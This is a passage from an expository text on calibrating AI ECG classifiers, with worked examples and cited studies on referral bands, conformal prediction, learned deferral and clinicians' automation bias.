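A hospital that only wants to rank patients can use such scores as they are. Otabor and colleagues calculate that if the Boston hospital could scan only 10% of these patients, scanning those with the highest scores would find 19.1% of the structural disease, compared with 10% if it picked patients at random. The real gain would be smaller because doctors don't pick at random.

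### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, sort the test patients into bins by score. For each bin, plot the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who have the disease on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated tool lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of patients in it:

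ECE = sum over bins of (patients in bin / all patients) × |observed frequency − mean score|

Here is an invented test on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| Score | Patients | Mean score | Diseased | Observed frequency | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0135 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 500 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
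| 0.4–0.6 | 250 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.0095 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 150 | 0.70 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0060 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.0035 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 200 | | | 0.045 |

An ECE of 0.045 means that the scores are off by 4.5 percentage points on average. This average is low because 9,000 of the patients score below 0.2, where the tool is nearly right. Among the 1,000 who score higher, and whom a doctor might have to act on, the average gap is 31.5 points.

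Some studies calculate ECE in a way that hides even more. Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, calculate it from the network's confidence in whichever answer it gives, so a score of 0.02 counts as 98% confidence in "healthy" and goes in the same bin as a score of 0.98. In the invented test, the 100 patients who score above 0.8 would share a bin with the 9,000 who score below 0.2. The bin's mean confidence would be 97.9% and its accuracy 99.0%, so the 35-point error among the 100 would be almost entirely hidden.

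Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether scores are too high or too low, and its average over several diagnoses can improve while one of them gets worse. In *Evaluator-Dependent Patient-Adaptive ECG Lead-Channel Allocation* (2026), a method that chooses which ECG leads a network uses had a lower average ECE than a fixed choice of leads, but its ECE for the "normal ECG" label was 0.028 higher.

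Calibration-in-the-large compares the mean score with the prevalence. The calibration slope is 1 when the scores are spread out correctly, and a slope below 1 usually means that high scores are too high and low scores too low. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none), so it reflects both calibration and how well the scores rank patients. For all eleven conditions, EchoNext-Mini had a worse (higher) Brier score than a tool that gave every patient the condition's prevalence as their score.

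### Repairing the scores

Developers usually correct the scores without changing the network. They fit a rule that converts scores into probabilities, using a calibration set of recordings that have known diagnoses and were not used to train the network.

Temperature scaling divides z by a constant, T, before the squeezing step. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. The method estimates only one number, so it needs the least data. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating deep networks, cites a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues that found temperature scaling simple and effective. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so the method can't fix scores that are all too high.

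Platt scaling estimates two numbers, a and b, and replaces the raw score z with a × z + b. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. The next table shows the result of applying each method to three raw scores. The Platt column uses a = 1 and b = −2.01, the size of the error in Ozek and colleagues' network.

| Raw score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 1, b = −2.01 |
|---|---|---|
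| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Ozek and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on 3,295 patients, of whom 287 had weak pumping, and applied it to the 4,092 patients from the other sites. The mean score fell from 28.4% to 8.6%, and the Brier score fell from 0.121 to 0.061. The AUC did not change, and after they converted the threshold to the new scale, the tool flagged the same patients.

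Platt scaling fails when the error on the log-odds scale does not follow a straight line, for example when a network is overconfident about high scores but accurate about low ones. The binning problem can also make calibration look better than it is. *VOLTA* cites a 2019 evaluation that found models were less well calibrated after temperature or Platt scaling than earlier work had reported.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of disease never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration patients by score and records each outcome as 1 for disease or 0 for no disease. Wherever one patient's value is higher than the next patient's, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Suppose five patients score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become 0.5,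 and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit a curve of almost any shape, but here it gives anyone who scores 0.7 or more a 100% chance of disease based on only two patients. It needs many diseased patients across the whole range of scores, and they are hard to find when the condition is rare.

Venn-Abers prediction reflects a shortage of calibration data by giving a probability interval instead of a single value. It runs isotonic regression twice with the new patient added to the calibration set, labelled healthy the first time and diseased the second. In the five-person example, a new patient who scores 0.8 and is labelled healthy is pooled with the patient who scored 0.7, and both get 0.5. Labelled diseased, the new patient gets 1, so the interval is 0.5 to 1. With thousands of calibration patients, one label hardly matters and the interval is narrow.

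*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the usual formula for reducing the interval to one number, where p0 and p1 are the lower and upper ends:

p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1)

For the patient who scored 0.8, this gives 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

The interval comes with a mathematical guarantee that one of its two ends is calibrated. The guarantee applies to frequencies among many patients, not to the true risk of any one patient. It also requires that the calibration patients and the new patient come from the same population. The other correction methods also depend on this condition, which a new hospital or a noisier device can break.

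### Correcting for prevalence

Ozek and colleagues' correction worked almost perfectly at the new sites, but the prevalence there was nearly the same as in the calibration set (8.72% versus 8.71%). At most clinics, the prevalence will differ by more than that. If only the prevalence changes, the odds formula given earlier adjusts the score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the odds of disease in the new clinic to those in the old one.

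A confidence score can overstate a patient's risk when the disease is rarer in the clinic than in the population used to calibrate the tool. If a tool is calibrated where 20% of patients have the disease, a score of 0.60 means a 60% probability of disease in that population. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 11%. This assumes that scores are distributed the same way in both settings among patients with the disease, and likewise among those without it.

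old odds = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

ratio = (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.082

new odds = 1.5 × 0.082 = 0.122

new probability = 0.122 / (1 + 0.122) = 0.11

The score suggests that the patient is more likely than not to have the disease, but the real chance is about one in nine. That figure depends heavily on the prevalence in the new clinic, which may be hard to know. If the prevalence is 4%, the same score means a chance of one in five.

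On the log-odds scale, the formula adds a constant to z, here −2.5. This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1, except that the constant is calculated from the two prevalences and requires no local diagnoses. Otabor and colleagues used the same idea to correct EchoNext-Mini. They added the log-odds of each condition's frequency in the training data, because the network behaves as if half of patients had each condition. If that frequency is 5.4%, a score of 0.40 for aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) becomes 0.04.

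The prevalence correction removed most of the error at the Boston hospital. The average score for weak pumping of the right side of the heart was still about 11%, nearly twice the true prevalence of 5.8%. Platt scaling with the hospital's own echocardiograms removed the remaining average error. The prevalence correction barely changed the calibration slopes, because adding a constant does not change how far apart the scores are.

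The formula assumes that the disease looks the same on the ECG in both places. This is doubtful when a tool moves from a hospital to general practice, where patients tend to have milder disease. A network may give mild cases lower scores, and the corrected probabilities will then be wrong even if the prevalence figure is right.

A published PPV needs the same adjustment. Rantula and colleagues reported a PPV of 99.5% for finding atrial fibrillation or flutter (a related rhythm) with a chest-strap ECG. Their patients had come to hospital with one of these rhythms, and the two rhythms made up 48% of the recorded time. If they made up 2% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, the PPV would be about 80%.

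### What ECG studies have measured

In *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on 526,656 ECGs from three datasets. The best methods accounted for both ambiguity in the recording and gaps in what the network had learned. Cardiologists also disagreed with each other more on ECGs where the network was uncertain.

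Most studies of AI ECG tools still don't report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Prediction of Sudden Cardiac Death*, a review, found that 3 of 20 studies reported it. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure* reviewed tools for a form of heart failure in which pumping looks normal and found no study that had formally assessed their calibration.

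The Boston study is the strongest recent test of a tool in a new hospital. Otabor and colleagues also ran EchoNext-Mini on its own developers' test data and found the same inflated scores for the eleven conditions, so moving to a new hospital did not cause the problem. The overall score for structural disease was close to calibrated in both places. But all the Boston patients had been sent for an echocardiogram, so the study didn't test the scores in people whom no doctor suspected of having heart disease.

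Calibration can get much worse when the recordings come from a different source. Rahman and colleagues compared 11 methods for estimating uncertainty in a network that detects AF in day-long recordings. The best method, which runs four small networks inside one, had an ECE of 0.007 on held-out recordings from the dataset it was trained on. On a different dataset, the ECE rose to 0.097 and the specificity fell from 99.4% to 58.1%. Both test sets were small, with fewer than ten patients in the first and 23 in the second. Part of the change may come from prevalence, since AF made up 64% of the first test set and 38% of the second.

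*From clinic to couch* (2026), a conference abstract, covers hospital ECGs, long-term monitoring and ECGs that patients take at home. Including more home recordings in the training data raised accuracy on home recordings from 91.7% to 94.8%. The network's uncertainty estimate rose for types of recording that were rare in its training data, which could warn users of a mismatch. The abstract gives no calibration results.

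There is little evidence on how noise affects calibration. In Bench's study, which used an optical pulse sensor instead of an ECG, Venn-Abers prediction reduced ECE from 0.087 to 0.059 on clean signals. When Bench added random noise, calibration worsened and false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 among 15,377 recordings. *TrustFlow-ECG* (Kamel and Nadeem, 2026) used ECGs with added noise. Its software cleans up the trace and estimates the error in the cleaned version, and isotonic regression cut the ECE of that estimate from 0.0385 to 0.0098. The estimate could warn a doctor about a bad recording, but it does not give the chance of disease.

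The same score can also correspond to different probabilities for different patients at the same hospital. For EchoNext-Mini's overall score, the calibration slope was 0.91 in patients under 65 and 0.79 in those aged 80 or over. It was 0.97 in women and 0.89 in men, and ranged from 0.89 in Hispanic patients to 0.98 in Asian patients. Ozek and colleagues' tool wrongly flagged 10.7% of healthy patients under 60 and 27.7% of those over 75, although weak pumping was about equally common in both groups. As a result, about 40% of the flagged younger patients had weak pumping, compared with 24% of the flagged older ones. Platt scaling would not remove that difference, because it converts a given score to the same probability at any age. Separate corrections for each age group might, but each would need its own calibration data.

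### Showing the result to a clinician

A binary flag is the simplest display, and it doesn't need a calibrated score. Ozek and colleagues' tool flagged the same patients before and after the repair, even though its raw scores were more than three times too high on average. But a flag doesn't distinguish between patients with very different risks. In the invented test of 10,000 patients, a threshold of 0.2 gives a PPV of 15.5%, but some flagged patients belong to a bin where 5% have the disease and others to one where 55% do.

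Tempus ECG-PH is one of the cleared tools that give only a yes-or-no answer. A likely reason is that sensitivity and specificity, the usual measures in a clinical test, require a fixed threshold, so the maker can test and sell the tool at one setting. To report percentages, the maker would have to show that about 10% of patients given a score of 10% have the condition, and about 40% of those given 40%. Those percentages could still be wrong at a hospital with a different prevalence. A yes-or-no answer is also easier to link to an instruction such as "order an echocardiogram".

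Risk categories, such as low, medium and high, let a hospital attach an action to each one, and small calibration errors won't move most patients into a different category. Patients near a boundary are the exception. If the boundary is 10%, a patient at 9.9% and another at 10.1% may get different care. Larger errors in the underlying probability also make the categories misleading. If the maker defined "high" as 40% or more in a population with 20% prevalence, a patient who just reaches that level has about a 5% chance of disease where the prevalence is 2%.

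A percentage gives a doctor the most freedom to apply a threshold that suits the patient, and the doctor can combine the percentage with symptoms and other tests. It also does the most harm when it is wrong, because a figure like 34% looks precise. A tool could also show the Venn-Abers interval, so that a doctor could tell a 34% based on thousands of similar patients from one based on a handful.

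Bench suggests also showing the expected consequence of each choice. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of AF. With Bench's cost figures, flagging the patient has an expected cost of 70% of $690, or $483. If untreated AF would carry a 2.5% yearly risk of stroke, not flagging has an expected cost of 30% of $1,123, or $337, so not flagging is cheaper. If the stroke risk were 5.5%, not flagging would cost $741 and flagging would be cheaper, even though the chance of AF is still 30%.

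However, the dollar figures depend on a cost model that the doctor can't see and may not agree with. Bench warns that showing a cost without the model behind it could make the figure seem more objective than it is. Bench did not test the display on clinicians, so it is unknown whether they would understand it better than a percentage or make better decisions with it.

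## Deciding which recordings to refer to a person

A classifier can flag a recording, clear it, or give no result and refer it to a person. The referral band is the range of scores for which it refers the recording. Other reasons to withhold a result need separate checks.

### Reasons to withhold a result

The simplest reason a recording can't be classified is a poor signal. A loose electrode or a moving arm can hide the P waves, and then neither software nor a cardiologist can tell whether the patient has atrial fibrillation (AF). The usual remedy is to record again, which is easy with a watch but much harder with a 14-day patch.

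Smartwatches often give no result. Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, checked the first 1,093 Apple Watch ECGs that patients sent in after ablation, a procedure that scars small areas of the heart to stop AF. The watch did not classify 342 of them (31.3%), including 161 it labelled "inconclusive" and 119 it labelled "high heart rate". Experts read 52% of the 342 as AF, or about 178 recordings, compared with about 456 of those the watch had labelled AF. More than a quarter of the AF was therefore in recordings with no result. These patients were likely to have AF and tended to send in abnormal or unclear recordings, so the share would be lower among healthy people. Still, an inconclusive result does not rule out AF. In 88.6% of cases, patients who got no classification recorded another ECG the same day, and the watch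 could often classify the repeat.

Studies that leave out inconclusive results make a tool look better than it is. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes a test of the Withings ScanWatch on 262 people. The watch's sensitivity for AF was 77.0% when the analysis counted every recording and 96.3% when it excluded those the watch had labelled "noise" or "other".

A score can fall near the threshold even when the signal is perfect, because the evidence for and against the disease is nearly balanced, given the harm each type of error would cause. Another recording a minute later will probably produce a similar score, so a person or a different test has to settle the question.

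A recording may also be unlike anything in the training data, because of a new type of device or a rare condition. The score may not reveal this, because a network can give a confident score to a recording unlike any it was trained on, so a developer can add a separate check. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* describes COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER compares each new patient with stored representative examples of patients with and without sepsis, and makes no prediction if the patient resembles neither group.

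Finally, the patient may be outside the tool's intended use. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared an updated version of Anumana's tool for detecting weak pumping, with the instruction not to use it on ECGs with a paced rhythm. In a paced rhythm, a pacemaker triggers the heartbeat, which changes the shape of the QRS complex. The tool's only outputs are "detected", "not detected" and "error", so it can't report that a case is borderline. A hospital could exclude paced ECGs by checking the patient's record before running the software.

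These checks should come before any decision based on the score, because the calculation below assumes that the score is a calibrated probability. It may not be if the signal is poor or if the developers never tested the classifier on similar patients.

### Deriving the band

Let p again be the probability of disease, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Let r be the cost of having a person review the recording, and suppose for now that the person is always right. Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × C_FN, flagging the patient costs (1 − p) × C_FP, and referral costs r. Referral is cheapest when r is below both of the other costs:

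r < p × C_FN, so p > r / C_FN

r < (1 − p) × C_FP, so p < 1 − r / C_FP

The referral band therefore runs from r / C_FN to 1 − r / C_FP. If a miss costs 50, a false alarm 2 and a review 0.5, the band runs from 0.01 to 0.75. Without review, the software would use the single threshold from the earlier formula, 2 / 52, or 0.038.

| Probability of disease | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
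|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.5 | Clear |
| 0.03 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 0.30 | 15.00 | 1.40 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 | Flag |

The band is lopsided because a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, the band would be centred on 0.5. A patient with a 3% chance of disease needs a review, while one with an 80% chance can go straight to treatment or further tests. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) traces the idea of letting a classifier abstain to Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

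The referral band disappears when the cost of review, r, reaches the expected cost of either decision at the threshold, which is 1.92 with these costs. This matters for hidden structural disease, where a cardiologist's reading of the ECG is a weak check and the real review is an echocardiogram. A false alarm leads to the same echocardiogram, so r is about equal to C_FP and the upper limit of the band falls to about zero. Flagging the patient is then the same as referring them, so a separate band adds nothing. A referral band is more useful for rhythms, which a person can check by looking at the trace.

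In the invented test of 10,000 patients from the calibration section, 9,000 patients had a 0.5% chance of disease after calibration, 500 had a 5% chance, 250 had 12%, 150 had 30% and 100 had 55%. With the single threshold, the software flags the 1,000 patients with a chance of 5% or more, which produces 845 false alarms and misses 45 of the 200 patients with the disease. With the band, it refers those 1,000 patients to a person instead, which removes all the false alarms and lowers the total cost from 3,940 to 2,750. The 45 misses remain because those patients scored below 0.01 and nobody looked at their recordings.

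### Readers who make mistakes

Real readers are wrong some of the time. Let s be the reader's sensitivity and c the reader's specificity, and suppose that they are the same at every score. Referral now costs r plus the expected cost of the reader's own errors, and the limits of the band become

lower limit = [r + (1 − c) × C_FP] / [s × C_FN + (1 − c) × C_FP]

upper limit = [c × C_FP − r] / [c × C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN]

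Two studies of people reading smartwatch ECGs for AF give realistic values for sensitivity and specificity. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, pooled results for trained medical staff and found 96% sensitivity and 95% specificity. *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* tested 196 primary care doctors and found 74.2% sensitivity and 85.0% specificity. The table uses the same invented costs as before.

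| Reader | Sensitivity / specificity | Referral band |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% / 100% | 0.010 to 0.75 |
| Trained staff | 96% / 95% | 0.012 to 0.36 |
| Primary care doctors | 74.2% / 85.0% | 0.021 to 0.082 |

The upper limit falls the most. A patient with a 30% chance of AF should go straight for a confirmatory test rather than to a reader who misses a quarter of AF cases, because the reader would too often cancel a correct flag. Even the narrower band may be too wide, because recordings that are hard for software to classify are often hard for people too. With paced rhythms, the odds that a primary care doctor would misread AF were 4.6 times as high.

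Referring a recording to a person can change how well they read it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using written case descriptions. Each clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with it. For one group, the software withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the selection was far better than any real tool could achieve.

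On the conditions that the software got wrong, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time when working alone, 41% when they saw the wrong predictions and 42% when they saw a message that the software was deferring to them. They gave unnecessary treatment 40% of the time alone, 55% with the wrong predictions and 41% with deferral. Clinicians may have thought "defers to you" meant that the condition was unlikely, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The study was an online survey and did not involve ECGs, but a developer who sets the band using a reader's accuracy without AI may overestimate what the review will catch.

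### Readers who run out of time

A hospital may not have enough readers to review everyone in the band. The saving from reviewing a patient is the cost of the best decision without review, minus r. It is greatest at the threshold, 0.038, and shrinks towards both ends of the band, so readers should start with the recordings closest to the greatest saving. This selects the same recordings as raising r until the number of referrals is one the readers can handle. For example, raising r from 1 to 1.5 narrows the band from 0.02–0.50 to 0.03–0.25.

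In the invented test, suppose readers can review only 500 of the 1,000 recordings in the band. If they review those of the 500 patients with a 5% chance of disease, they prevent 475 false alarms. If they review the 500 with probabilities closest to 50%, the obvious meaning of "most uncertain", they prevent only 370. The software flags everyone else in the band, so the number of misses is the same either way.

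### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines its two main measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the software gives a result, and selective risk is the average error among those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the software refers more or fewer cases. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better.

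A curve describes performance on one test set, and performance may differ at the next hospital. The curve also may not show what kinds of errors remain. In the invented test, the software with a band gives a result for 90% of patients with an error rate of only 0.5%, but all of those results are "no disease", so the software has found none of the sick patients itself.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found a similar pattern in real data, using software that reads images of the digestive tract. When the software kept only the 25% of cases it was most certain about, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from specificity, which reached 98.5%, while sensitivity on those cases was still only 61.1%. The software recognised normal images well, but most of the abnormal ones still needed an expert.

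### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set contains the true one. If a developer has 999 calibration patients and wants the set to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, the developer records the probability the software gave to the true answer for each patient and finds the 100th lowest. If that probability is 0.30, the set for a new patient includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. When the probability of disease is 0.1, the set contains only "healthy". When it is 0.4, the set contains both answers, and the software refers the patient. The referral band is therefore 0.30 to 0.70, and it comes from the 90% target instead of from costs.

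The conformal guarantee is an average over all patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that it also requires the calibration patients and the new patients to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same population. Even then, it doesn't ensure that the software detects disease. In a clinic where 2% of patients are ill, software that always answers "healthy" would meet a 90% target and miss every case. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that conformal sets are most likely to fail where a classifier is confident and wrong.

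A developer can calibrate the software separately on patients with and without the disease, so that at least 90% of the sick patients get a set of possible diagnoses that includes the disease. This requires data from many sick patients, and it doesn't control the error rate among the patients whom the software clears, because that rate also depends on prevalence. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* argues that safe use needs separate guarantees for the patients on whom doctors act and those whom the software defers.

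Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, applied a related method to ECGs. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 hospital ECGs, and a network that gives a probability for each of 23 diagnoses. The software lists every diagnosis above a single cut-off. The developers choose the highest cut-off that satisfies

[n / (n + 1)] × average share of diagnoses missed + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target

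where n is the number of calibration recordings. When the target was to miss at most 20% of diagnoses, the average list had 1.95 entries. At 5% it had 4.13. The share actually missed stayed close to the target. But the target treats every diagnosis alike, so the software could meet it while missing more of the dangerous ones. A list of four possible diagnoses also leaves most of the work to the doctor.

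Conformal prediction's guarantee weakens when patients differ from those used for calibration. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) tested this on EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity, and found that standard methods covered the true answer too rarely. A version that relies on similar calibration recordings improved coverage by up to 20%.

### Learned deferral

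In learned deferral, the developer trains the network to decide when to refer a recording. The usual method adds "defer" to the possible answers and attaches a cost to choosing it. Training then balances the cost of referrals against the cost of errors. In principle, this can take account of the reader's strengths, so that the network refers a recording only when a person is likely to do better. In theory, training with a suitable loss function leads to the best trade-off, but only for patients like those in the training data and with the costs set during training. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, warn that poorly fitting the part that decides when to refer can jeopardise the whole system.

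In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned methods of referral with five that refer a case when an estimate of uncertainty exceeds a limit. They tested the methods on glaucoma detection rather than ECGs, using 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed the disease. If a method refers the right cases, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise as it refers more.

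With both learned methods, accuracy rose and then fell as they referred more photographs, with the decline starting at about 15% referred for one and 40% for the other. One had learned the shortcut of referring mostly photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Small changes in the cost setting caused large jumps in the number of referrals. Three of the five uncertainty methods improved steadily as they referred more, including the simplest, which uses the network's ordinary score.

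The researchers then added blur or random noise to the photographs. Under noise, one learned method consistently referred cases it would have got right. Only two of the uncertainty methods still worked properly, and one of those gave uncertainty values so small that setting a limit would be impractical. On photographs from a different camera, no method classified well enough for referral to be worth testing. The study covered one disease and only two learned methods, but its results still favour uncertainty-based referral for ECGs, where noise is common and a hospital may want to change the costs without retraining the network.

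### Filtering by cost: the Bench study

Bench tested whether software should refer the predictions with the highest expected cost instead of those nearest 50%. The task was detecting AF from an optical pulse sensor (photoplethysmography, or PPG) rather than an ECG. The test data were 15,377 segments of 25 seconds each, from only 24 people. Bench first recalibrated the scores with Venn-Abers prediction. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the network missed about 60% of the AF segments even without added noise.

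Bench compared two rules for discarding predictions. The simple rule discards those closest to 50% and uses a threshold of 0.5. The cost-aware rule discards those with the highest expected cost and uses the toy cost model's thresholds for the three stroke risks (0.381, 0.293 and 0.218). Bench measured the average cost of the remaining predictions across a range of discard rates, then repeated the test with three levels of random noise. The table shows the change in average cost under the cost-aware rule relative to the simple rule.

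| Added noise | Stroke risk 2.5% | Stroke risk 3.7% | Stroke risk 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5% | −8.1% | −13.2% |
| Light | −0.1% | −3.3% | −10.9% |
| Moderate | +0.5% | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| Heavy | 0.0% | −0.2% | −0.5% |

The cost-aware rule helped most when a miss counted as much worse than a false alarm. Under heavy noise it made almost no difference, because the network labelled about 93% of the segments as AF, and no way of sorting the predictions could make up for this. Part of the gain came from better thresholds. When both rules used a threshold of 0.5, the improvements without noise were only 1.5%, 3.0% and 5.5%.

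The model assumes that a discarded prediction costs nothing, because the watch can measure again. This sets r to zero in the band formula, which makes referring everyone the cheapest policy. The study can therefore compare ways of ranking predictions, but it can't show how many to refer. If each referral cost $76, Bench's figure for a doctor's visit, and the doctor was always right, the band at a 2.5% stroke risk would run from 0.07 to 0.89. Bench also counts a year's stroke risk for every missed 25-second segment, although the watch may well detect AF in the next one.

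### How referral fails

A referral band catches only errors on recordings with uncertain scores. The 45 missed patients in the invented test all had scores that looked safe. Widening the band to include them would mean reviewing another 9,000 recordings, or 200 for each patient found. At r = 0.5 that would cost 100 per patient, twice the assumed cost of a miss. A check for unfamiliar recordings might catch some of these errors, but not those where the recording looks like an ordinary healthy one.

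The other failure is a referral band so wide that people still do most of the work. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes software that withheld an automatic result for 67.6% of skin images from its original source. On images from a different source, this rose to 88.5%, and the conformal sets contained the true answer only 84.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network*, by Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues, describes a Brazilian network that handles about 7,000 ECGs a day. If a tool referred 88.5% of those, cardiologists would still have to read about 6,200.

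Some services divide the work between several reviewers. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* reports on a British screening study in which 2,141 people recorded 162,515 ECGs. Software found nothing abnormal for 603 people. A nurse reviewed the other 1,538 and referred 190 to cardiologists. Together, the software and the nurse screened out more than 90% of participants, but the software alone removed only 28%, so the nurse's judgement became as important as the software's.

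A second program can also reduce the number of recordings that a person has to review. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* compared the built-in software of four consumer devices with a separate AI algorithm on 824 recordings. The share of inconclusive results was 16% with the built-in software and 1.2% with the algorithm. *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar second analysis within one system. When the average confidence for a ten-second segment is low, the software measures the timing and shape of the beats in more detail and classifies them again. It doesn't do this for every segment, because extra measurements from a noisy signal can cause the network to make errors. A recording that is still unclear after the second analysis would need review by a person.

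## Designing a human review that catches the classifier's errors

A human reviewer improves on a classifier only by correctly disagreeing with it. This is harder when the reviewer has already seen the classifier's answer, and harder still when the disease leaves no sign on the ECG trace that a person can recognise.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine did not flag (an error of omission). A doctor makes the first kind of error by prescribing an anticoagulant because the printout wrongly says atrial fibrillation (AF), and the second by skimming an ECG headed "normal" and overlooking a heart attack. The FDA considers automation bias when it decides how to regulate decision support.

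*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. Its clearest measurement of the bias comes from a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

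### Experiments with ECGs

The ECG experiments began with older, rule-based programs. In a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, 30 resident doctors read 23 ECGs with or without a computer's diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses swayed them significantly, according to *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* by Novotny, Bond and colleagues. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a trial that gave 105 residents a short case description and one ECG. Some copies carried a wrong computer reading of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The wrong reading did not significantly change how the residents interpreted the trace, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. A hospital that audited only the final ECG reports would miss this kind of error.

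Novotny and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 readings. Fifteen cardiology trainees and 15 trainees from other specialties each read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. They read them once without help, once with a single suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and once with four suggestions that always included the correct one. The cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong single suggestions and the others accepted 42.3%. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the correct ones. The trainees' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right, so a hospital can't rely on reviewers to know when they have accepted a wrong suggestion.

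Trainees who see wrong suggestions half the time have good reason to be suspicious. Errors may be harder to reject when the software is usually right. In the Swedish primary care study by Lindow and colleagues, 91% of the program's AF and flutter readings were correct, and doctors accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

Computer readings also help people on average. *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 892 doctors, nurses, students and other staff. With a computer report, their accuracy rose by 15.1% and they spent 52 seconds less on each ECG. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the participants had already read the same 30 ECGs without the report.

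Reader studies of neural networks mostly find that the software outperforms human readers. Patel, writing for the medical digest JournalFeed, summarises a 2025 comparison in which 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists judged from 18 ECGs whether patients needed immediate catheterisation. The ECGs were deliberately difficult and included conditions that mimic a heart attack. The doctors were right about 66% of the time, while the software, Queen of Hearts, was right on 16 of the 18 ECGs (88.9%). The doctors did not see the software's answers, so the study does not show whether it would have helped them. They also came from a single community health system, according to The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast.

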